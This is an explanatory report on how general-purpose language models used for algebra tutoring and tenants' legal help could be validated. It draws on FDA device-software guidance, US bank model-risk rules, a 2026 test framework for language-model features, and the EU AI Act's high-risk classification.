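# Validating general-purpose language models for tutoring and legal assistance

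## Why a model without a fixed use is hard to validate

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, largely by having it fill in missing words, and then usually trains it further to follow instructions. The finished model can help with both algebra lessons and eviction hearings, even if its training wasn't aimed at either. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call such models general-purpose and contrast them with task-specific AI, such as a credit-scoring system. The builders of a credit-scoring system know that it will take in loan applications and should predict repayment, so they can test it on past applications with known outcomes. The builders of a general-purpose model leave students, lawyers and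 tenants to decide what to use it for.

Validating software means showing that it serves its intended use for its actual users. If nobody has fixed a model's use, there is nothing definite to validate it against. (EU law uses the related term "intended purpose," which has its own legal meaning.)

### The model, the application and the specification

People usually use a language model through an application, which combines the model with instructions, tools, an interface and rules of use. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a setting of its chatbot ChatGPT that offers hints and guiding questions instead of finished solutions. The company created this setting by writing new instructions with teachers and other experts, without training a new model. Students can switch it on and off during a conversation, and OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations"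 so that it could revise the setting quickly. A year later, the company released a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how the company automatically moves users to that version if its system estimates that they are under 18.

Two people who type the same question into ChatGPT may be using different applications, and a student may switch applications between messages by pressing a button. Testing the underlying model alone covers neither case. Wang and colleagues argue that concrete harms can be identified only by considering a model together with the setting in which people use it.

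Engineers also distinguish validation from verification. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of medical devices, defines verification as gathering objective evidence that the product of each development phase meets the requirements for that phase. It defines validation as confirming that the specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses" and that the software can consistently fulfil them.

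Suppose a school requires that its tutoring chatbot never reveal an answer before the student has made one attempt. Checking transcripts for breaches of that rule is verification. Validation means checking whether students taught under the rule learn any algebra. The chatbot could pass the first check and fail the second, for instance if students discover that typing "no idea" counts as an attempt. Likewise, a legal chatbot might meet a requirement to cite only real cases and still send a tenant to court with the wrong form.

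The FDA guidance also covers off-the-shelf software, which may have many capabilities that a device maker doesn't need. The device maker must ensure that the software works in its chosen application, so the problem of validating a many-purpose product for one purpose is older than language models. The FDA could assume that a manufacturer chooses the use and answers for it, and the whole sequence of plans, tests and records in regulated validation depends on that assumption. With a chatbot, the choice is made by the user, such as a tenant who opens it on a phone.

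### Reliability and three kinds of validity

A model is reliable if it gives much the same result for the same input under the same conditions. A tutoring chatbot is unreliable if it accepts a line of algebra on Monday and marks the identical line wrong on Tuesday. A legal chatbot is unreliable if it gives one tenant two different deadlines for the same eviction notice. A highly reliable chatbot can still be incorrect, for example if it gives every tenant in a building the same wrong deadline.

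Construct validity concerns whether "the test is measuring the concept it claims to measure", according to NIST's *Measure*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary playbook on AI risk. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems. The same score is even weaker evidence of skill at tutoring, since many people can solve an equation but cannot explain it to a fourteen-year-old. In law, an exam question states the facts that matter, whereas a client usually doesn't know which facts matter, so a high exam score is weak evidence of skill at advising clients. Such weak links between scores and claims are common. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), reviewed 445 language model benchmarks,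 which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Internal validity concerns whether something other than the tool explains the result. If students who choose to use a chatbot earn better marks than classmates who don't, the reason may be that keener students signed up. If a law firm gives its AI tool to its strongest associates first, their fast, clean memos are weak evidence that the tool helps. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, extend the term to cover leakage, as when a model's training data included the exam questions and its score partly reflects memorization.

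A result has external validity if it holds for other people, settings and model versions. OpenAI built study mode with college students in mind, so good results with them would not show how well it works for a thirteen-year-old. A legal chatbot that performs well on one state's eviction law may do badly on another's, or on the same state's after the legislature amends it.

### One chatbot, four uses

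The table shows four people who might open the same chatbot on the same evening. The brief in the third row is the written argument that a lawyer files with a court.

| Use | User | Outcome that matters | Worst plausible error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining algebra | A student who wants to understand | Solving new problems later, without the chatbot | A convincing account of a wrong method, which the student then practises | A teacher who sees the student's working; the student, rarely |
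| Doing the homework | A student who wants to be finished | For the student, a good mark; for the school, a true picture of what the student can do | Flawless work that hides how far the student has fallen behind | The teacher, through a test in class |
| Drafting a brief | A lawyer | A sound argument in less time | An invented or misdescribed precedent that reaches the court | The lawyer before filing; afterwards the opponent or the judge |
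| Advising on an eviction | A tenant without a lawyer | Taking the right step before the deadline | A wrong deadline, or false assurance that no defence exists, so that the tenant does nothing | Perhaps nobody before the hearing, unless the tenant reaches a legal aid office |

The homework row differs from the others because the use can fail even when the chatbot gets everything right. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the United States are reassessing or abandoning homework as students hand it over to AI. The request may be identical in the first two rows. "Solve 3x + 7 = 22" can come from a student who has already found x = 5 and wants to check it, or from one who wants to avoid doing the work. OpenAI has added reminders to its teenage version that are meant to detect when a user is shortcutting an assignment and steer that user towards study mode. The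 application therefore has to guess the use from the conversation, and validation has to test that guess as well.

Much of the difference between the lawyer and the tenant is in their ability to check the chatbot's answers. A lawyer can look up a precedent, but a tenant may have no way of telling good advice from bad. Mukundan and colleagues point out that accurate legal information does not solve this, because a correct statement of a rule does not establish that a particular person lacks a viable claim. Whether they have one depends on the jurisdiction, current law and facts that the chatbot may never have asked for. For example, it might correctly state how much notice a landlord must ordinarily give without asking whether the tenant lives in subsidised housing, where other rules may apply.

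Suppose a test finds that the chatbot's answers are 95% accurate in both algebra and law (an invented figure). If a lawyer's brief cites twenty cases and each citation has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two in three such briefs would contain at least one bad citation, which is tolerable if the lawyer checks every citation and dangerous otherwise. For the tenant, the risk depends on who gets the wrong answers, and that might be almost entirely people who left out an important fact. The student who wants to understand may do better with the chatbot and worse once it is gone, and counting correct answers would not detect this. High accuracy also makes it more attractive for students to hand their homework over to the chatbot, so raising accuracy to 100% would make the school's problem worse.

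Skill surely carries over to some extent, so a model that does well on many hard problems is more likely to do well on the next one, and few people would pick a weak model as a tutor. But Wang and colleagues call the relationship between measured capabilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous", and Keller and colleagues list the strength of that relationship among the open questions of their field. A good general score looks like a fair reason to shortlist a model, but it is a poor reason to let a tenant rely on it for legal help.

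### The missing population of inputs

The obvious remedy is to write a separate test for each use. This helps, but it runs into a statistical difficulty. A test score is normally an estimate of something larger, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the reasoning. For a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, the empirical error is the average penalty ℓ over the items:

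empirical error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Evaluators use this number to estimate the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the inputs the model will face. The estimate requires enough items that represent those inputs and played no part in training the model.

An example, again with invented figures, shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a legal chatbot gives correct advice to 98% of users who supply all the relevant facts and to 60% of users who leave one out. On a test where a tenth of the questions lack a fact, it scores 94%. If half of real tenants left out a fact, it would be right 79% of the time. A longer test with the same mix of questions would only measure the 94% more precisely.

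The population is reasonably clear for a credit-scoring system but not for open conversation, because what people type depends on several things that the test itself may alter. People write different messages when they see a button marked "Study and learn" than when they see an empty box. What they write also depends on what they know. A tenant who has never heard that the law may forbid evicting someone for complaining will not think to mention having complained about the heating. Each message also depends on the replies before it. When one chatbot answers an algebra question by asking what the student has tried, the student will send an attempt, while a student whose chatbot prints the solution will send the next question on the sheet. If a school replaces the second chatbot with the first, the old transcripts contain follow-up messages that its students would no longer send.

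Mukundan and colleagues argue formally that anyone can write down a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but that doing so gives no reason to think future conversations will follow it. They add that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that produces the next message. They also describe a 2026 medical experiment by Bean and others in which the way people interacted with the models greatly affected the results. The language models did well on ten medical scenarios when tested alone, but among 1,298 participants, those who used the models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group with its usual resources. Some users gave incomplete information, the models misread some of it, and users did not always follow good recommendations.

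Validators could sample prompts from large public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but each collection reflects the users whom a particular service attracted. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) notes that a collection can consist entirely of prompts written by real people and still not represent anyone else. If tenants facing eviction had no chance of being included, enlarging the collection will not add them. A company's own logs are better evidence about its own users, though they still come from past users of a past version. Auditors may be unable to collect prompts directly from schoolchildren, so *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which uses Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot Khanmigo as its example, suggests using the sample prompts that chatbot owners publish. Those prompts probably show recommended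 use rather than how a student in a hurry behaves.

Many test designers use whatever material is readily available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items solely from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% did so in part, while 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. They mention maths questions borrowed from an exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle, so success on it would not predict performance on numbers that are harder to work with.

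How evaluators gather inputs can change their verdict on the same application. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) objected that published results tended to rely on selected tasks and the best available prompts, and they studied what happened when people prompted the models directly. They tested GPT-3, which is now out of date, but their objection still applies. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) tested applications both with fixed prompts and with people using them in realistic settings. Based on annotators' ratings, a meal planner's risk score was 6.30 out of 10 with the fixed prompts, which were eight messages about one menu of hamburgers and hot dogs, and 3.56 when people planned their own meals. A travel planner's score was 0.72 with fixed prompts and 3.06 in realistic use. Part of each gap may come from the scoring, because the annotators'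 questions differed somewhat between the two settings.

Testing is still worthwhile. Mukundan and colleagues accept that an evaluator may be able to justify a choice of input population for a bounded workflow, such as the questions that one school's ninth-graders ask one tutoring application during algebra lessons. For other uses, they recommend that evaluators test plausible scenarios and make narrower claims, stating which tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions the evidence covers.

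Evidence about tutoring and legal help comes in several forms. Tests of legal answers compare a system's output with the law, and tests of teaching behaviour examine how a system responds to a learner. Randomised trials of tutoring assign students or classes to work with or without AI, then measure what they learn. Experiments on legal work measure what people produce with AI's help. Court records and usage data come from outside the laboratory, and monitoring after release tracks what happens as the model, its users and the law change.

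## How medical devices and bank models are validated

Makers of medical devices have had to validate their software for decades, and large banks do something similar with the models they use to predict losses. Both start by writing down what the software or model is for.

The FDA's 2002 guidance describes how to validate medical device software. Manufacturers read it alongside IEC 62304, an international standard from 2006, amended in 2015, that lists the processes for building and maintaining medical software. IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A company that complies fully with the standard must still show separately that its product meets patients' needs.

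The 2002 guidance remains in force except for section 6, which dealt with software that runs factories and quality records. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) superseded that section. A rule that had taken effect on 2 February 2026 replaced most of the regulations that the 2002 text cites with the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, so the method still applies, although many of the section numbers in the 2002 text are out of date. Both guidance documents are recommendations, and the duty to validate comes from the regulation.

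### One requirement from start to finish

A hypothetical phone app calculates insulin doses. Its maker states that the intended use is for adults with type 1 diabetes to work out how much rapid-acting insulin to inject before a meal. This excludes children and hospital patients on an insulin drip, and it means the app has to work for someone standing in a restaurant queue.

The maker then asks how the app could hurt such a person. It might calculate a dose from an old blood sugar reading. If the person's sugar has fallen since, the app will suggest too much insulin and the person may pass out. IEC 62304 has three safety classes, based on the worst harm the software could contribute to after taking into account protections outside it. This app would probably be in class C, which covers possible death or serious injury and requires the maker to write a detailed design for every unit of code.

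The manufacturer writes a requirement to address the hazard: if a reading is more than 15 minutes old, the app must request a new one instead of suggesting a dose from it. The FDA wants manufacturers to check, among other things, that each requirement is testable, complete and clear. "Use recent readings" would fail that check because two testers could disagree about whether the app had met it.

Programmers now have to decide how the app will determine a reading's age. The maker records which hazard led to each requirement, which code implements it and which test checks it. This practice is called traceability. Anyone can follow the links forwards to find hazards that no requirement covers, or backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. These records also matter to the regulator. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the software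 documentation the agency generally needs to review a device before sale.

The testers write down the expected result of each test before they run it. They test the app with readings that are 14, 15 and 16 minutes old, a reading with no time stamp, and a phone that has just crossed a time zone. They start with single units of code, then test how the units work together, and finally test the whole app. The FDA accepts that nobody can test all possible inputs, and warns that a test that finds no errors may have been superficial.

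The FDA guidance then calls for testing at the user's site, in actual or simulated use, including checks that users respond properly to warnings. Suppose twenty people try the app over a simulated lunch and six of them, annoyed at being refused a dose, type in the old number by hand so that it gets a new time stamp. The app still passes every earlier test, but the requirement doesn't protect these six people, so the maker has to change the requirement.

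Two years later, the maker adds support for a new brand of sensor, which stamps each reading with the time it was sent rather than the time it was taken. The 15-minute rule hasn't changed, but a delayed reading now looks recent. To catch such problems, the FDA expects manufacturers to analyse how any change, even a small one, affects the whole system. Manufacturers also rerun tests that the software used to pass, which engineers call regression testing. The agency examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those cases, a change made after initial production and distribution had introduced the defect. The figures are old and come from a time when the manufacturer usually decided when its software would change.

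After release, the maker collects complaints and must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Suppose a user complains that the app refused to give a dose. The refusal was correct if the reading was 40 minutes old, but a failure if it was two minutes old. The maker can tell which it was only because it wrote down when the app should refuse.

Some of this work could start on a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it. The table shows how much of each step could be done at that stage.

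| Step | Progress possible without an intended use |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Cannot begin, apart from general ones such as response time and data security |
| Risk analysis | Cannot begin for harm from wrong answers, because nobody knows who will act on them |
| Testing the code | Can begin: a programmer can check that two clock times compare correctly |
| Tracing tests to needs | Cannot begin, because there are no stated needs at the other end |
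| Validation with users | Cannot begin, because there is no basis for choosing the users, their tasks or a pass mark |
| Controlling changes | Can begin as a comparison of old and new answers, but nobody can say which differences matter |
| Surveillance | Can begin as a collection of complaints and logs, but often cannot separate a failure from a misuse |

The FDA guidance also describes statistical testing, which is directly relevant to the missing population of inputs. Engineers generate large numbers of random inputs from an "operational profile", which describes expected, hazardous or malicious use. The method can reveal rare combinations that neither designers nor testers thought of. It requires a usable profile and a stable product, and the provider of an open-ended chatbot may have neither.

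IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for bought components that weren't built for medical use, which would presumably include a general-purpose language model inside a medical device. In the two higher safety classes, the device maker has to specify what it needs the component to do and review the supplier's published list of known faults. A language model's wrong answers are much harder to list than a database's faults, because they depend on what people type.

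### Three questions about medical software

In 2017, the FDA issued *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD): Clinical Evaluation*, guidance drafted by an international group of regulators for software that is itself a medical device. It divides the evidence into three kinds. Evidence of a valid clinical association shows that the software's output is linked to the medical condition. Analytical validation shows that the software computes that output correctly from its input. Clinical validation shows that using the output achieves the intended purpose for the intended patients, in the course of their care.

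Mukundan and colleagues illustrate the difference with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It leaves visible signs on the retina, so there is a biological reason to look for it in photographs. In 2016, Gulshan and others tested a program on existing photographs, judging it against a standard set by ophthalmologists. The program detected cases needing referral with high sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears). Mukundan and colleagues accept the result as support for that detection task, but they say that using the program to guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic requires further validation. Photographs there may be worse, the patients may differ, and the program may lack clinical context.

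Even when a program's accuracy is fixed, the value of its output depends on where it is used. In an invented example, a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its warnings are right. In a screening programme where only 10 of every 1,000 people have the disease, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so about one warning in twelve is right. The screening programme therefore needs a plan for the 99 people worried by false warnings, and it may need a different cut-off.

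A medical product can fail because its output isn't linked to the patient's condition, however accurate that output is. A program that measured earlobes to a hundredth of a millimetre would be no use for diagnosing depression. The link is harder to define for a language model, because a single conversation may contain a possible diagnosis, a dose, a judgement of urgency and some words of comfort. Each would need its own link to the patient's condition and its own standard of correctness.

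### From silent running to randomised trials

Hospitals can approach the third question in stages. They often begin by running the software silently on real cases as they arrive, without staff acting on its output. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends this "shadow" stage for high-risk features built on language models. Researchers can compare the stored output with what happened without putting patients at risk. Silent running also tests the software on the blurred photographs and half-completed forms that a tidy test set might leave out, but it cannot show whether a tired doctor would have believed a wrong answer.

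A silent period also has to be long enough. If dangerous errors occur at a rate p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

P(no dangerous errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If software makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 cases, a test needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A clinic that runs the software on 300 cases and sees no dangerous errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. A 1% rate would be far too high for software that advises thousands of people.

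The next step is a small live study, in which some staff see the output and can act on it. Zhou suggests limited rollouts with close monitoring and preset stopping rules, and lists error rates, completion times, user satisfaction and near misses as possible measures. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers this early stage and emphasizes safety and how people use the system. Such studies can show that nurses ignore a warning, or that doctors stop reading the notes themselves. They usually involve too few patients to show an improvement in health, and without a comparison group, any improvement might be due to the extra attention.

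A randomised trial creates a comparison group by assigning patients, doctors or whole clinics to conditions at random. In 2020 an international group published CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general rules for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to state what the AI system is for, where it fits in the course of care and who is meant to use it. They also have to identify the version they tested and explain how they chose its input data and handled data that were poor or missing. They describe how people worked with the system, what expertise those people needed and how its output contributed to decisions. The report should analyse the system's errors, or explain why it doesn't, and say whether others can access the system.

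These are rules for reporting, and a weak trial can follow all of them. But they make it harder to describe what was tested only as "AI". Readers can find out whether a trial tested software alone or software plus a specialist who corrected it. The two kinds of trial would support quite different claims.

The version item is awkward to apply to language models. Zhou cites Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, who argue that a single trial of a frozen model is a poor fit for systems that developers update and hospitals adapt. They propose letting models change during a trial, under the trial's governance and with continuous monitoring. That would bring the trial closer to how hospitals use such systems, but it would also make it harder to tell which version produced the result.

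### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has a more general way of handling planned updates. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without submitting a new application for each one. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

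A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out a protocol covering the data, any retraining, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control those risks.

For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might expect to support new cameras. The plan could commit the company to testing each camera on 2,000 fresh photographs and releasing the update only if sensitivity stays above 90% (both numbers are invented). If the company wanted the program to detect glaucoma too, it would need a new application, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

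The arrangement works best when the manufacturer controls the change. If a company builds a medical chatbot on a supplier's model, the supplier may alter thousands of behaviours in one update without describing any of them in a form that a plan could include. The company could ask for a fixed version of the model and test each successor before switching. But once the supplier retires the fixed version, the company has to switch even if the successor has not passed.

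### Generative AI and the FDA

Generative AI raises a problem for the FDA before any testing begins, because US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. A chatbot sold for diagnosing illness is a device, but a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms may not be if its maker doesn't offer it for that purpose. The FDA can look beyond the label to advertising and other evidence of what a company intends. But a company that keeps its product's purpose vague can still avoid the whole sequence of requirements, tests and reports.

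In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering a device's intended use, how users interact with it, its performance in different groups of patients, and monitoring after release. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised at that point. The FDA asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression, and then what would change if the company sold it over the counter or offered it to younger patients. The underlying technology could be the same in every version, but selling it over the counter would remove the safeguard of a clinician who has examined the patient and may notice if they get worse.

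In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions. Congress had already excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, provided, among other conditions, that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the revision, the FDA said it would also not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Legal assistance has much the same divide between lawyers, who can look up a precedent, and tenants who cannot.

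### Banks validate the models they buy

In medicine, most of the responsibility for validation falls on the manufacturer, whereas US bank supervisors look to the institution that uses the model. The current guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued in April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7, which articles on AI governance still often cite.

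Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which applicants will fail to repay a car loan. According to the Federal Reserve, effective model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Validators then examine the model's design and compare its predictions with real results. If the model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank would look for the reason and perhaps recalibrate the model. The bank also keeps monitoring the model as its customers and the economy change. If managers later want to use the model for mortgages, it is good practice to consider further analysis of that use.

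The supervisors expect a bank to validate a vendor's model even if the vendor refuses to share its code or data. The bank can still examine the vendor's account of the design, compare the model with others and track its results. The supervisors also look for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The FDA has a similar principle and describes validating one's own work as extremely difficult.

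The bank guidance states that a sound model with accurate output can still carry high risk if someone misuses it. This applies well to general-purpose chatbots. A school or law firm that buys one is in roughly the same position as a bank, but it usually has far fewer statisticians.

But the April guidance doesn't apply to chatbots. It defines a model as a complex method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can carry out tasks as well as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, that they plan to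 request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The agency uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what most people call AI. It prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it. The framework groups sixteen components under six headings, the first of which is purpose.

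The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may define a permitted use by documenting what the system should and should not do, who may start it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

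The word "may" makes this optional, since the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Still, the framework shows how an institution can define the intended use that a model's developer left open. If a bank limits a general-purpose model to summarising customer complaints for trained staff, its validators have a specific use to test. The bank also has to stop employees from using the same model to decide loans.

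### A test plan for language-model features

In a 2026 proposal, Zhou tries to adapt the medical and banking methods for everyday software testing. The proposal covers language-model features in regulated products. Its main example is an assistant that answers questions about how to use a clinical research platform and is supposed to avoid giving medical advice.

Zhou pairs six kinds of risk with tests:

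| Risk | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with expert-approved answers; checks that each answer agrees with the documents retrieved |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant should refuse or redirect |
| Loss of privacy or security | Made-up personal details placed in the data, followed by attempts to extract them |
| Bias | Pairs of requests that differ only in a detail such as age or ethnicity |
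| Instability after changes | A fixed set of important cases, rerun after each change to the model, instructions or documents |
| Deliberate misuse | Attempts to break the assistant's rules, with successful attacks kept as future tests |

Each test also covers a particular part of the product, such as the filters that block forbidden requests, the part that retrieves documents and writes instructions for the model, or the screens that people see. Testing these parts separately helps a team find the cause of a failure. For example, if the assistant gives an outdated instruction, it may have retrieved an old manual or misread the right one.

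The regression test differs from the one for the insulin app. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so Zhou doesn't require identical text. The team checks whether the new version has broken a constraint, for instance by leaving out a required step or answering a question it should refuse. The team might run all the tests after a change of model supplier, but only some after a small edit to the instructions.

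Most of these tests depend on a declared scope. The research platform's assistant should refuse to suggest a treatment, even a correct one, because its job is to explain software. For a general-purpose chatbot, testers could still look for harmful advice, but "out of scope" would mean very little. The factual tests also depend on scope, because experts need to know the task before they can decide which facts an answer must include.

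Zhou based the framework on published research, regulatory guidance and practical experience with an assistant of this kind, and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations or uses. It is therefore unknown whether teams that adopt it release fewer faults or have fewer incidents than teams that don't. The framework also assumes that the team can see logs and control the system's settings, which may not be true when another company hosts the model. Zhou sets no pass marks, so if a team ran all six kinds of test and found that an update had made the assistant more accurate but slightly worse at refusing medical questions, it would still have to decide for itself whether to release the update.

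## What the law requires of AI used for teaching and legal help

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also classifies stand-alone software, such as a tutor or a legal adviser, by its intended purpose. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name, defines that purpose. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems.

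The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Advertising counts, as do the instructions and the technical documentation. A company that promotes its chatbot as an exam marker has given it that purpose, even if the instructions never mention exams.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Four are in education: deciding admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and watching for cheating during tests. In justice, it covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses by bodies that settle disputes out of court. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that only does minor work, such as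 sorting files before an assessment, unless the system profiles people.

The most detailed official interpretation of these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the Commission was expected to publish guidance by 2 February 2026 and presented this draft on 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final text won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

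### Four uses, tested against the text

| Use | Class under the Commission's draft | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains algebra | Not high-risk | Its reports feed into a student's marks, or it decides which level the student enters |
| A chatbot grades work that counts towards a final mark | High-risk | It only averages marks that teachers have already given |
| A judge uses a research tool | Not high-risk if it only finds documents; probably high-risk if it draws legal conclusions from them | The judge's tool starts choosing precedents to fit the facts of the case |
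| A chatbot advises a tenant | Not high-risk under the justice heading | A court or mediation body uses it to help decide the dispute |

The European Commission treats human oversight as something the law requires of high-risk AI systems, so having a teacher or judge review the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

The Commission reads the high-risk category as covering summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not formative evaluation, which gives students feedback as they learn. The algebra chatbot therefore falls outside the category, as do tutoring systems that give personalised feedback and adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of exercises. Software that students choose to use for themselves is also excluded, unless it leads to a recognised credential.

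That reading is narrower than the Act's own words. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An AI tutor that sets more fractions exercises when a student is failing at fractions is doing something very like that. Parts of the Commission's draft are also hard to reconcile. Its section on levels of education includes systems that work out which course or training module a student should take next. A chatbot that moves a ninth-grader from linear to quadratic equations could be an adaptive tutor, which is exempt, or a system that picks the next module, which isn't. The Commission could separate the two by how much the choice affects the student, since a week of exercises matters less than next year's maths class, but it hasn't done so.

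AI used for grading is easy to classify, at least when the grade counts. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, gives exam scoring as its example of a high-risk use in education. Tutors are harder to classify when their output influences grades. The Commission's draft includes a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit, with grades and suggestions for improvement. The Commission calls it high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they decide marks. An identical assistant whose reports went only to students would probably be exempt.

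For tools used by judges, the Commission distinguishes retrieval from reasoning. A tool that searches case law by keyword is not high-risk. One that suggests precedents after analysing the facts, or infers a legal argument from several sources, probably is. Tools that summarise may or may not be high-risk. The Commission would exempt a public case-law database that answers plain-language searches and summarises decisions, but it treats a tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text as probably high-risk. Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetch documents and then write an answer from them, can do both the exempt and the high-risk task in a single reply. The same tool may also give a judge a list of cases in response to "adverse possession" and a legal argument in response to three paragraphs of facts.

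The tenant's adviser falls outside the high-risk rules because parties and their lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. The Commission also excludes chatbots on court websites that tell visitors about deadlines, required documents and available remedies. So if a tenant misses a hearing because a chatbot gave the wrong date, the high-risk rules don't apply, whether the chatbot belonged to a private company or the court.

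The principle behind this is that exam graders and judges' tools help an institution decide something about a person who can't opt out, whereas the tenant chose to consult the chatbot. That principle makes sense for protecting people from official power, but it is a poor guide to where a wrong answer does the most damage. The tenant is owed one basic protection. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

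### Testing the product and using it properly

The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release, using measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. It must also manage risks, keep technical documentation, state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. These requirements are the part of the Act closest to medical device validation. For education and justice, though, the provider generally checks its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems.

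The deployer is the school, court or firm that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November, with comments open until 15 January 2027. A school that fills in the template will have considered who could be harmed by a grading system, but the Act leaves measuring the system's accuracy to the provider.

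Companies that provide general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document each model and its evaluation, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must include the tasks the model is intended to perform, though a long list would be enough. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for "systemic" risks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and report serious incidents. This testing could show whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but none of the duties requires anyone to test whether it can teach algebra. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to fine model providers a year later.

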